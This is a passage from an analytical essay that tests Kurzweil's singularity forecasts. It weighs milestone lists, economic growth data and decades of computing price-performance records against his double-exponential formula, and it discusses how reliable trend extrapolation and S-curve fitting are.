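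Pooling the lists addresses the suspicion that Kurzweil picked events to suit his theory. It cancels out the quirks of individual compilers but not a bias they all share, and they were all looking back from roughly the same moment. The fifteen lists are also not fully independent. Two of them bear Modis's name, and the canonical milestones largely reuse the same material, so they are not a second confirmation.

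*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis 2024, first published in 2022) gives the dates of all 28 milestones, so anyone can check the line. Of the 27 intervals between milestones, 26 last between 35 and 75 per cent of the time remaining until 2000. The figure is 51 per cent for the group of events around the Cambrian explosion, 43 per cent for the invention of agriculture and 55 per cent for the industrial revolution. The exception is the last interval, from the mid-century cluster of nuclear energy, the transistor and DNA to the internet, at 90 per cent. The regularity in the lists is therefore real and covers an enormous range, but the village chronicle is even more regular although nothing in the village was speeding up.

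A quantity that can be measured without choosing events would give better evidence. Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, uses the energy that flows through each gram of a system every second. This figure rose about thirtyfold as animals evolved from fish to mammals and birds, over hundreds of millions of years. It rose about thirtyfold again between early farming societies and modern technological ones, in roughly ten thousand years. The comparison is rough, because a society is very different from an animal's body, but it supports the view that change has accelerated over the longest timescales. The measure is a poor guide to intelligence, since a jet aircraft scores higher than the society that builds it. Chaisson accepts that machines may surpass people, but he considers this no more significant than many earlier transitions and is sceptical of attempts to forecast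 it.

Faulty memory probably can't explain the whole acceleration, because people would have to have forgotten a great many Stone Age inventions. But the chart does not show what kind of curve the acceleration follows, and the forecast depends on that.

### An S-curve or a hyperbola

Modis used the same milestones to reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil's. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all 28 are equally important, so the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to that time. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis fitted two curves to these values: an exponential and a bell-shaped curve, which is the shape of an S-curve's growth rate. Both fit about equally well except at the most recent point, which the exponential overestimates,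 but their forecasts are very different.

| Future milestone | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

The curve in the right-hand column is exponential in the number of milestones but hyperbolic in calendar time. Each gap is a little under half as long as the one before, so the dates converge around 2021. Modis wrote that none of the five milestones had arrived. He concluded that complexity was at its peak and would soon begin to decline.

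Modis (2025) later revised the list in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counting AI as a milestone of 2023. That was ten years earlier than his S-curve had predicted and fourteen years later than the exponential had. A new fit, which uses only milestones since people domesticated fire, puts the next one around 2050 to 2052.

This is thin support for an S-curve. The data depart from a plain exponential only from the Renaissance onwards, so the result depends on about six milestones. One of the four main lists came from ChatGPT, though Modis checked and edited it. He also grouped the events into periods that lengthen geometrically towards the past, which may help to produce geometric spacing. The physical argument is no stronger. Modis compares history to cream mixing into coffee, where the pattern becomes more complex and then simple again. That is a closed system, but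 Modis calls the world an open one. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that the same data could be the first half of an S-curve or the approach to a singularity.

Modis takes the memory problem seriously. Someone once told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. He argues that the greatest milestones survive in memory, and that people are unlikely to have forgotten any since the Renaissance. This is reasonable for printing and the steam engine, but less convincing for the latest entries, which matter most to the curve. Ranking AI alongside nuclear energy within two years of its arrival is open to the same doubt as ranking Facebook alongside the internet.

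Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-term history with mathematical models, re-analysed the milestones in 2018 by fitting a hyperbola directly and estimating the final date from the data. The best fit was around 2029. We can see why from Modis's dates. If we measure to 2000, the last interval takes up 90 per cent of the time remaining at its start, which is out of line with the others. If we measure to 2029, it takes up 57 per cent, which is in line. But measuring to 2045 gives 47 per cent, which is also in line. For agriculture, the choice of final date makes almost no difference. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the last few milestones, even though the data cover billions of years.

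History since 1995 provides a small test. If milestones followed a hyperbola ending in 2029, there would have been three or four more by now, but Modis counts one. A hyperbola ending in 2045 predicts one, in the early 2020s, which happens to match Modis's date for AI. This mildly supports Kurzweil's date but not his theory, which has no infinity in it. Korotayev does not expect an infinity either, and interprets the final date as a turning point after which change slows down.

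In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) also questions whether acceleration is universal, finding that the growth of complexity in the universe at large slowed over a few billion years after the Big Bang. Kurzweil's six epochs begin with physics and chemistry, so this growth seems to have slowed during at least part of the history he describes.

### Whether the economy is speeding up

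Economic output is a better test than milestones because it doesn't depend on anyone's list of great events. The economist Robin Hanson divides the history of the economy into "growth modes", each with its own steady exponential rate. According to the passage that Hutter quotes, the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era and every fifteen years since the industrial revolution. Hanson inferred the early rates from population.

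Farming made growth about 280 times faster, and industry made it about 60 times faster again. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time from fifteen years to somewhere between three weeks and three months. Hanson suggests that machines with superhuman intelligence could cause such a jump. Unlike Kurzweil, he describes long periods of steady growth separated by sudden jumps, so even if growth is not accelerating now, a jump could still come soon. But two earlier jumps are a very small sample, and they do not show when a third would happen.

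A measured quantity can also stop accelerating. The world's population grew faster and faster for a long time, but in Modis's fit the number of people added each year peaked in 1997.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who also compiled a long series of computing prices, looked for signs that information technology was about to speed up the whole economy. In his model, growth depends on how easily information can replace ordinary inputs such as labour and materials. If the replacement is easy, the economy shifts towards computing and growth rises. Otherwise, the parts of the economy that computers can't improve limit overall growth. Nordhaus (2016) tested whether spending was shifting towards the goods whose prices fell fastest, whether capital was taking a larger share of income, and whether productivity growth was rising, among other signs. Most of the tests found no sign of a coming speed-up.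 Capital's share had risen, as the model requires, but productivity growth had not. Even the favourable trends would have taken around a century to reach the levels that correspond to a singularity in the model.

Later figures for the United States are consistent with this. Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited* finds that the economy grew by more than 3.5 per cent in only two years between 2002 and 2024: 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil discusses this "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book.

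The Australian economist John Quiggin thought technological progress had become very slow outside computing and communications. His *Singularity draft review* (2005) begins with his copy of Kurzweil's book, which took six weeks to reach him by post, about as long as a steamship would have taken a century earlier. The review explained why computing could advance so quickly without speeding up the rest of the economy. Quiggin republished the argument in October in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) because he thought it applied to the debate about AI.

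His argument depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, or how strongly people respond to a change in its price. If the elasticity is exactly 1, a one per cent fall in price leads people to buy about one per cent more, and total spending stays the same. Suppose the price of computing falls a thousandfold, which takes twenty years if it halves every two years. Spending on computing then roughly quadruples if the elasticity is 1.2, but falls to a quarter if it is 0.8. In the second case, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy carries on as before.

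Quiggin calls this a knife-edge, because the familiar growth rate of about three per cent continues only if the elasticity stays very close to 1. In 2005 he thought it was slightly higher, but he also suggested a reason for it to stay near 1. In problems such as weather forecasting, each equal improvement requires multiplying the computing power, so cheaper computing produces only steady progress. But industries that become digital can begin to progress as fast as computing. By his estimate, technical progress in communications jumped from four or five per cent a year to seventy per cent around 1990.

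The case for much faster growth from AI rests on that last possibility. Earlier computers could replace only some of what workers did, so human labour still limited growth. An AI that could do nearly any job would remove much of that limit, and each fall in the price of computing would open up new uses. If the part of the economy that computers drive grows by 40 per cent a year and the rest by 2 per cent, total growth is about 4 per cent when that part is a twentieth of the economy and 21 per cent when it is half.

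Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, accepts this conclusion. He writes that if superintelligent agents become a reality, AI will grow fast enough to take over the economy. He finds it slightly more plausible at present that AI will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unchanged, but he says that nobody can tell for sure. The older evidence does not settle the matter either, because Nordhaus tested an economy in which computers could not replace most workers. It does show that decades of exponential progress in computing were not enough to speed up growth. Faster growth would require machines that can do a much wider range of work, which depends on Kurzweil's third premise, that computation brings intelligence.

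### From a trend to a destiny

Critics also accuse Kurzweil of turning a trend into a purpose. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the law of accelerating returns began as a reflection on computer hardware and ended as a goal built into the universe. As evidence, they cite the words "meaning" and "purpose" from the start of the 2005 book. This is a little unfair, because Kurzweil says there only that he has tried to understand the meaning and purpose of the changes he has seen. But the same chapter does call a universe saturated with intelligence "the destiny of the universe".

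Bess compares this with the views of Hegel and the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who also saw history as moving towards a final goal. He argues that nobody could verify or refute such a claim without standing outside history. He also thinks it ignores the possibility of catastrophe. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to a nuclear war that could have ended the upward path. Bess concludes that humanity probably has no fixed destiny.

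Kurzweil answers that destiny is an observation about where the trends lead, not a basis for the forecast. This is logically right, since his equations contain no purpose and deleting the word "destiny" would not change any of his dates. People can also check the dates 2029 and 2045, unlike a claim about cosmic purpose. The 2005 chapter does not treat a good outcome as certain, and it warns that the Singularity will also give more power to humanity's destructive side.

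The criticism is stronger against the milestone chart. All of Modis's canonical milestones from the last 28 million years or so concern apes or humans, although every other branch of life kept evolving. The compilers chose the events that led to themselves and their technology, so unsurprisingly the line through those events seems to lead to us.

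## Has computing followed the predicted curve?

Computing gives Kurzweil's thesis a fairer test than milestones do, because anyone can look up how fast a machine ran and what it cost. The formula Kurzweil fitted to the record in 2001 also gives definite values for years that have since passed. Computing has kept growing exponentially, but it has fallen well below his curve. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought hundreds of times less computing power than the formula gives for 2026, and the gap was widening.

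### The 49 machines

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted the speed that $1,000, adjusted for inflation, bought in 49 "famous calculators and computers" from the 20th century. They belong to five paradigms: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, the relay machines of wartime codebreakers, vacuum-tube computers, the transistor computers of the first space launches, and computers with integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. Kurzweil concluded that the growth of computing began before integrated circuits and will continue after them.

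On a logarithmic vertical axis, steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Kurzweil's points curved upwards instead, because the doubling time had shrunk from about three years to one. He fitted this formula to them:

cps per $1,000 = 10^[6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11]

In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11, or −5, so $1,000 buys one calculation every 100,000 seconds, a little over a day. The first term grows by a factor of 3.4 per century while the 11 stays fixed. This makes the formula a double exponential, with a doubling time that halves every 57 years.

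| Year | cps per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 (2.5 billion) | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | about 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2026 | about 10^17 | 10.5 months |
| 2045 | 10^24.4 | 8 months |

The formula's doubling time averages 2.8 years for 1910–1950 and 2.0 years for 1950–1966, close to the three and two years Kurzweil reported. He also used the formula to predict that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain in 2023. He kept that date in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, although he had halved his estimate of the brain's capacity.

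The data behind the curve are rough. *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, the list of sources for the chart in the 2005 book, consists largely of online chronologies, but also includes a magazine article and a 1961 history of army computers. Famous machines are also not a systematic sample of what buyers could get for their money. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the industry was adding one million instructions per second per $1,000 every day. If performance doubled every year, that implies about 500 to 700 million instructions per second per $1,000, roughly a quarter of what the formula gives for 2000. An error of that size is hardly visible on a chart that covers fourteen orders of magnitude, and it shifts a predicted date by only two or three years.

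### Other records of the 20th century

The most thorough independent series comes from *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), which covers the prices and speeds of 253 devices. Its unit of computing power is the speed of a person with pencil and paper, who takes about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers. Because machines took on new tasks over time, Nordhaus linked several measures: addition times for early calculators, formulas that combine memory with calculation time for early computers, and standard sets of programs for modern ones. He found that computing became about seven trillion times cheaper between 1850 and 2006.

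The next table converts Nordhaus's rates of price decline into doubling times for computing power per dollar. He compared the typical machine of one period with that of the next, so the formula's figures are averages between the approximate midpoints of the same periods.

| Periods compared | Kurzweil's formula (years) | Nordhaus (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Late 19th century and 1900–39 | 4 | 63 |
| 1900–39 and 1940s | 2.7 | 13 |
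| 1940s and 1950s | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 1950s and 1960s | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1960s and 1970s | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1970s and 1980s | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1980s and 1990s | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 1990s and 2000–06 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Nordhaus's data strongly support Kurzweil for the years around 2001, when computing power per dollar was doubling about once a year. But they don't show a smooth acceleration across the century. Computing improved at about the same pace as the rest of the economy until the Second World War, then suddenly began improving much faster, most likely in 1944. Progress slowed in the 1970s and sped up again from the mid-1980s.

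By Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 should have bought about 6,000 times as much computing in 1940 as in 1900. In 1946, however, an abacus champion from the Japanese postal ministry beat the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan in four of five contests. The abacus champion took an average of 75 seconds to add fifty numbers, and the calculator operator took 120.

The early data are poor, as Kurzweil could object, but not poor enough to hide a 6,000-fold improvement. Nordhaus agrees that his figures from before 1945 are subject to large errors, and he considers his estimates reasonably reliable for only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940. Still, estimates for the same early machine differ by up to a factor of three, which is far less than the improvement in question. Differences in method probably explain more of the disagreement. Nordhaus includes the cost of running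 a machine as well as buying it, and an adding machine needed a clerk to operate it all day. The choice of dates also matters, because an average over 1910 to 1950 hides both three slow decades and the rapid gains from electronics.

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested the shape of the curve statistically, using six series on storage, bandwidth and calculating speed. Some of the series are measured per dollar, and five reach back to the 19th century. The researchers kept only machines that no earlier one had beaten, then fitted the family of curves from the W^p model of feedback, which includes the plain exponential as a special case. In all six series, p was above 1 by more than chance would explain, which means growth was hyperbolic.

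This rules out a plain exponential over the whole period, as Kurzweil had argued, but it does not establish his double exponential. Nagy and colleagues found that two plain exponentials joined at a break fitted better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, while the double exponential fitted worse than the hyperbola in four. The differences were too small for a firm ranking. The result also does not show that feedback alone could produce such growth, because the series do not separate the effect of better tools from that of larger budgets.

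The candidate curves lie close together over the years with data but diverge sharply afterwards. In Kurzweil's curve, the growth rate keeps rising, while a curve with a single break in the 1940s could continue at a constant exponential rate indefinitely. The data came from a collection published in 2006, so the curves can be tested against the two decades since then.

### Tuomi's criticism

A more radical objection is that even the familiar exponential is partly a myth. Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) traces how the law's meaning changed. In 1965, Gordon Moore wrote about the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component, which he expected to double every year. In 1975, he wrote about the most complex chips and expected their number of components to double every two years. Others later turned this into a doubling of processing power every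 18 months, and then of processing power per dollar.

Tuomi found that none of these versions matched the data. The number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 chip of the 1980s, and every 54 months across the early Pentium families. Instructions per second doubled in a little over three years. Economists who adjusted computer prices for quality had found declines of 20 to 30 per cent a year, which Tuomi converted into halving times of 45 and 32 months. (He seems to have used the formula for growth instead of decline. A price that falls 20 per cent a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls 30 per cent halves in 23.)

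In a 2003 reply, Kurzweil argued that Tuomi's figures still showed exponential growth, only with longer doubling times. He had also argued in the 2001 essay that transistor counts are the wrong measure, because speed per dollar includes improvements in design, such as parallel processing. Nordhaus's results support him. When Nordhaus measured how fast computers performed actual tasks, he found much steeper price declines than official statistics had. Tuomi's sample also includes cheap and low-power versions of each chip, which were not designed to set records.

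Tuomi's criticism mainly weakens the idea that computing power per dollar follows a law with a fixed rate of growth. It does not refute exponential growth itself, but Kurzweil's dates depend on a particular rate. If the doubling time is three years instead of one, a billionfold improvement takes ninety years instead of thirty.

### What $1,000 buys now

The research group Epoch AI gives the best current prices in *Chip performance per dollar*, which tracks 24 kinds of AI chip. How the chips compare depends on numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. A chip can do more calculations if each one uses fewer bits, and neural networks work well at surprisingly low precision. Epoch AI therefore counts bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each.

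At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought, on average, about 1.4 × 10^15 bit-operations per second. This is equivalent to at most 9 × 10^13 operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 3.5 × 10^14 on 4-bit numbers. The table compares these figures and two individual chips with the formula's value for 2026, 1.1 × 10^17.

| Hardware | Precision | Operations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall against formula |
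|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 | 16-bit | 3.8 × 10^13 | about 2,900-fold |
| Average AI chip bought in late 2025 | 16-bit | 9 × 10^13 | about 1,300-fold |
| Average AI chip bought in late 2025 | 4-bit | 3.5 × 10^14 | about 300-fold |
| Google TPU v6e at Google's own cost | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^14 | about 250-fold |

The dollars in Kurzweil's prediction were worth nearly twice as much as 2025 dollars, so adjusting for inflation would almost halve the shortfalls. But the comparison also understates them, because the prices cover only the chip on its card or module, whereas Kurzweil's machines were complete computers, and the speeds are theoretical peaks that real programs seldom reach. By his formula, computing should have reached the level of the average late-2025 chip in about 2016 at 16-bit precision and 2018 at 4-bit precision, so it is seven to ten years behind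 the curve.

The AMD RX 7600, a consumer graphics card, delivered less than a hundredth of the computing per dollar that Kurzweil's formula gives for 2023. It cost $269 at launch and could perform about 21.5 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, or 8 × 10^13 for $1,000. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a defence of Kurzweil's curve on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless uses this card to extend his chart to 2023 and finds the trend "essentially unabated". The card can still appear to fit the curve because the chart covers so many orders of magnitude that two of them take up little space. Kurzweil's own recent charts also show a gap. He has cited an Nvidia chip that performs half a trillion calculations per second for each dollar, or 5 × 10^14 for $1,000, less than a fortieth of his formula's value for 2024.

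Kurzweil's better defence is that, from 2000 onwards, his curve includes a hundredfold allowance for the cheaper calculations of neural networks. Ordinary computing could therefore be 100 times below the curve without contradicting it, at about 10^15 calculations per second in 2026. The average AI chip falls short of that target by a factor of only about three at 4-bit precision and thirteen at 16-bit.

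But the fair comparison is with 10^17, because the figures in the table already include this saving. Engineers design AI chips to multiply and add the low-precision numbers that represent neural connections, so applying another factor of 100 would count the saving twice. It is also unclear how the allowance entered the formula, which has no hundredfold jump at 2000. Kurzweil expected much of the saving to come from partly analog circuits, which mainstream AI chips do not use for these calculations.

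### How fast computing is improving

Computing is also falling further behind the curve. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023 (plausible range 36 to 66 per cent), doubling every 1.7 years. The formula requires growth of 120 per cent a year in 2026, so the gap grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year.

Three years are too short to establish a reliable trend, especially as progress was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A longer comparison gives nearly the same rate as the average over the three years. Nvidia's GB300, the newest Blackwell chip in the data, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the company's P100 was at its launch in 2016. Under the formula, the gain over those nine years should have been about 770-fold.

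Lower precision makes the progress look faster. The P100 worked with numbers of 16 bits or more, and the GB300 can use 4-bit numbers. If we count operations regardless of precision, the gain rises from 37-fold to about 150-fold, or a doubling every fifteen months. That is still well short of 770-fold, and lowering precision further can add little, because two more halvings would leave one bit per number.

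Earlier estimates vary, but they show a marked slowdown after the years that Nordhaus studied. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found that the cheapest hardware took 10 to 16 years to improve tenfold in the years up to 2017, compared with about four years over the previous quarter-century. The doubling time therefore rose from a little over one year to between three and five. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives a doubling time of 2.1 years for the graphics processors used in machine learning. The only figure close to Kurzweil's in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* is 1.08 years for "Huang's law", which is named after Nvidia's chief executive and describes the speed of chips, not their price.

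These estimates cover different hardware and different kinds of calculation, so their exact order means little. Together, they still count against a double exponential, under which doubling times should have fallen below one year by about 2015 and kept shrinking. Every later estimate of the doubling time for performance per dollar is well above a year. But the recent rate is faster than that of the 2010s, so progress has not steadily slowed either.

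If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49 per cent a year, $1,000 will not buy 10^16 operations per second until around 2034, even at 4-bit precision. The predicted date was 2023. Computing would not reach the value that the formula gives for 2045 until the early 2080s.

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. The GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, according to Epoch AI, and its maximum power is 1,400 watts, compared with 300 for the P100. It does about 43 times as much work per joule, which is a doubling about every 1.7 years. Memory has improved more slowly, with both the capacity on each chip and the data transfer speed doubling only about every four years, according to Epoch AI. Processors increasingly wait for data, a problem engineers call the "memory wall", so peak speeds exaggerate how much more useful work a new chip can do.

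### The sixth paradigm

Kurzweil expected the curve to continue because he thought a new paradigm would replace the flat chip. In 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end "no later than the year 2019", when transistors would be only a few atoms wide. He considered it obvious that the next paradigm would build circuits in three dimensions. His favourite candidate was the nanotube, a tiny cylinder of carbon atoms, and he wrote that one cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain. He also listed three-dimensional silicon chips, optical and crystalline computing, DNA computing and quantum computing.

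The economist Arnold Kling objected that Kurzweil gave no reason why the technologies that replace chips should improve at the old rate. Economists consider it dangerous to extend a trend through a change in the structure that produced it, and a move away from chips would be such a change. Kurzweil could point to four earlier changes of technology, but on Nordhaus's figures the move to electronics greatly changed the rate of improvement. The earlier changes show that growth can continue when the technology changes, but not that it stays on the same curve.

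No molecular computer has replaced the silicon chip. Every chip in the table above is an integrated circuit made by photolithography, like those of 2001. Three-dimensional construction has become important mainly in memory. Flash storage chips have hundreds of layers of memory cells, and AI processors sit beside stacks of memory chips connected by vertical wires. Processors are harder to stack because they produce much more heat, and most of their transistors still lie in a single layer. Three-dimensional silicon was on Kurzweil's list, so he was right about the direction memory would take, but he was wrong to expect three-dimensional circuits to take over computing by about 2020. Nanotubes have played almost no part.

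Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, credits most of the gains to larger numbers of transistors, other improvements in manufacturing, and designs specialised for AI. Speed on 16-bit numbers grew by 36 per cent a year. Coarser number formats and tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, increased speed further. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, declares the law over after fifty years but expects its end to open up many new opportunities. The success of specialised chips fits that expectation, because companies had less reason to design them when general-purpose processors were improving quickly.

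Whether this counts as a new paradigm depends on the definition. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), an investor's update of Kurzweil's chart, treats the moves from general-purpose processors to graphics processors, and then to chips specialised for neural networks, as paradigm shifts like the earlier ones. But these chips are all integrated circuits with different designs, whereas vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits are different physical technologies. If any redesign that keeps progress going counts as a new paradigm, the claim that a new paradigm always arrives can never fail. Kurzweil's 2001 forecast was more specific, and so far it has mostly not come true.

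### Better chips and more money

The total computing power available for AI has grown much faster than performance per dollar, because companies have also spent far more. The table uses Epoch AI's quarterly data to split each year's growth in computing power into growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. Multiplied together, these two give the total growth.

| Year | Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power bought |
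|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1 times | 1.2 times | 3.8 times |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 3.1 times |

Higher spending accounted for about 85 per cent of the growth in 2024, measured in orders of magnitude, and a little over 40 per cent in 2025, when Blackwell chips arrived in large numbers. Kurzweil's model implies that more spending also makes chips improve faster, but one good generation of chips is too little evidence to confirm this.

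Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the longer-term growth in newly sold computing power at 2.5 times a year. Better performance per dollar accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and higher spending for the remaining factor of about 1.7. Spending accounts for even more of the growth in computing power used to train the largest language models. That computing power has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while its cost has grown 3.5-fold, so better performance per dollar explains a factor of only about 1.4.

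Kurzweil predicted how much computing power a fixed sum would buy, so growth in the total does not confirm his curve. His formula has computing power per dollar growing 2.2-fold a year in 2026. The total is growing slightly faster than that, but computing power costs far more than he predicted. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips, which would cost $39 billion at the H100's 2025 price. On Kurzweil's curve, the same computing power would cost about $13 million in 2026.

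For AI, total computing power may matter more than the price of computing, since a company with enough money can build a very capable system on expensive hardware. Over decades, however, price becomes decisive because the size of the economy limits spending. World output is roughly $115 trillion a year. If spending on AI chips kept growing 1.7-fold a year from its 2025 level while the world economy grew by 3 per cent a year, it would equal all of world output around 2038. Well before then, growth in total computing power would have to slow towards the rate at which chips improve, unless AI made the economy grow much faster.

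## How far a trend can be trusted

Kurzweil fits a curve to past data and extends it forty years to reach the Singularity and about two centuries to reach the saturation of the solar system. His curve for computing was hundreds of times too high after 25 years, but one failure does not discredit the whole method. Researchers have tested extrapolation on dozens of other technologies, using only the data from before a past date to predict what came after it. Simple exponential trends did fairly well over ten or twenty years, but there is almost no evidence about how they do over a century.

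### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

On an S-curve, the proportional growth rate is r(1 − x), where r is the starting rate and x is the share of the ceiling reached. The factor (1 − x) damps growth, but it has almost no effect while x is small. The table compares an S-curve with the exponential it resembles at the start, for a quantity that at first doubles every two years.

| Years | S-curve, share of ceiling | Exponential, share of same ceiling | S-curve's growth rate compared with r |
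|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.01% | 99% |
| 7 | 10% | 11% | 90% |
| 13 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 90% | 900% | 10% |

In practice an exponential and an S-curve are even harder to tell apart, because a forecaster has to estimate the starting rate from the data. An exponential that doubles every 2.08 years meets the S-curve at 1 and 10 per cent of the ceiling and stays within 3 per cent of it in between. Transistor prices typically stray from their trend by about 25 per cent in a year, which would hide a difference that small. Even with data up to the halfway point, a forecaster could draw an exponential that stays within about 30 per cent of the S-curve. Seven years after the halfway point, the exponential from the table is ten times too high.

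*Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* describes predicting a sigmoid as estimating the strength of damping that may be invisible in early data. A ceiling a million times above the present level slows growth today by one part in a million. The steady past growth of computing is therefore no evidence that the ceiling is more than a few doublings away, and Kurzweil needs physics to show that it is.

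Fitting an S-curve to the data causes the opposite problem. *Forecasting* (2020), a review, warns that fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow, especially when the data are noisy. It advises forecasters to prefer the fit with the highest ceiling, and says some researchers don't trust any estimate of the ceiling made before the curve's midpoint.

The two methods have recently given very different forecasts for AI. The research group METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at four minutes. METR fitted an exponential to its results, while *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fitted S-curves to METR's data and predicted a plateau in the near future.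 AI models kept improving rapidly for the rest of the year, so these curves seem to have flattened too early, as fitted S-curves tend to do.

### When the next S-curve arrives late

Kurzweil's succession of paradigms keeps growth smooth only if each new technology is nearly as good as the old one by the time the old one slows down. Suppose both double every two years at first, and the old one has reached half its ceiling. If the new one is almost level with it, buyers switch and see no slowdown. If the new one has reached only 1 per cent of the old one's ceiling, it needs another 13 years to catch up. During those years the best available technology improves twofold instead of about a hundredfold. Growth then resumes at the old rate, but every later level arrives about eleven years late. The new technology can make up the delay only by growing faster than the old one did.

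In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) argues that when a paradigm stops yielding gains, pressure builds to research the next one. That pressure may bring a successor sooner, but it cannot guarantee that a suitable one exists. Computing had five paradigms by 2000, which means four handovers in about a century, all successful. At that pace, the trend would need eight more to last another two centuries. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, gives a rough idea of the odds. After four successes in four attempts, it gives a 5/6 chance that the next handover succeeds, but only a 5/13 chance, or 38 per cent, that the next eight all do. Kurzweil could reply that better tools make each handover easier. But people drew up the list of paradigms because computing had succeeded, which makes its perfect record weaker evidence that future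 handovers will succeed.

A successor can also be worse in some respects. Végh (2017) reports in *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* that around 2007 extra transistors stopped making single processors much more capable, and manufacturers began to put several processors on each chip. Extra processors speed up only work that a program can divide among them. If 95 per cent of a task can run in parallel, a thousand processors finish it 19.6 times as fast as one, and no number of processors can reach 20 times. Neural networks happen to divide very well, so this limit has affected AI less than many other uses of computers. A single measure such as price-performance does not show this difference between uses.

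### Sixty-two technologies and six laws

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) was the first large test of technology forecasts. The researchers collected annual costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with each series covering between 10 and 39 years. For every possible starting year, they fitted a formula to the earlier data, forecast the later costs and measured the error, a method they call hindcasting.

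They began with six formulas. In the generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time:

cost = B e^(−mt)

In Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls as people gain experience of making something. If x is the total number of units made so far,

cost = B x^(−w)

A third formula used only the current year's production, to capture economies of scale, and the others were variants or combinations. One combination, of Moore's and Wright's laws, matched past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. An extra term can make a formula fit the past better but predict the future worse. This is a reason for caution about Kurzweil's extra term, which makes the growth rate itself increase.

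Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. With errors measured as powers of ten, the square root of the typical error started at about 0.17 and rose by about 0.025 for each year of the forecast. A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 2.8 after twenty. Forecasts with errors of that size are still useful, because the fastest-improving technologies improved a thousandfold or more in twenty years.

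These results help Kurzweil by confirming that exponential improvement is common and that people can forecast it, but they also weaken his case for treating information technologies as special. Kurzweil (2010) restricts the law of accelerating returns to information technologies because a bit of information needs so few resources, and he dismisses the example of razors with ever more blades because shavers are "not (yet)" an information technology. Nagy and colleagues, however, found the same kind of curve for chemicals and beer, with slower rates. Computing improves unusually fast, but the exponential form of its improvement needs no special explanation.

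Moore's and Wright's laws performed so similarly because production usually grew exponentially too. If the number of units made so far doubles every two years, a cost that halves with each doubling also halves every two years, so no one can tell from past data whether time or experience is responsible. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law forecast too much progress, the other usually did as well.

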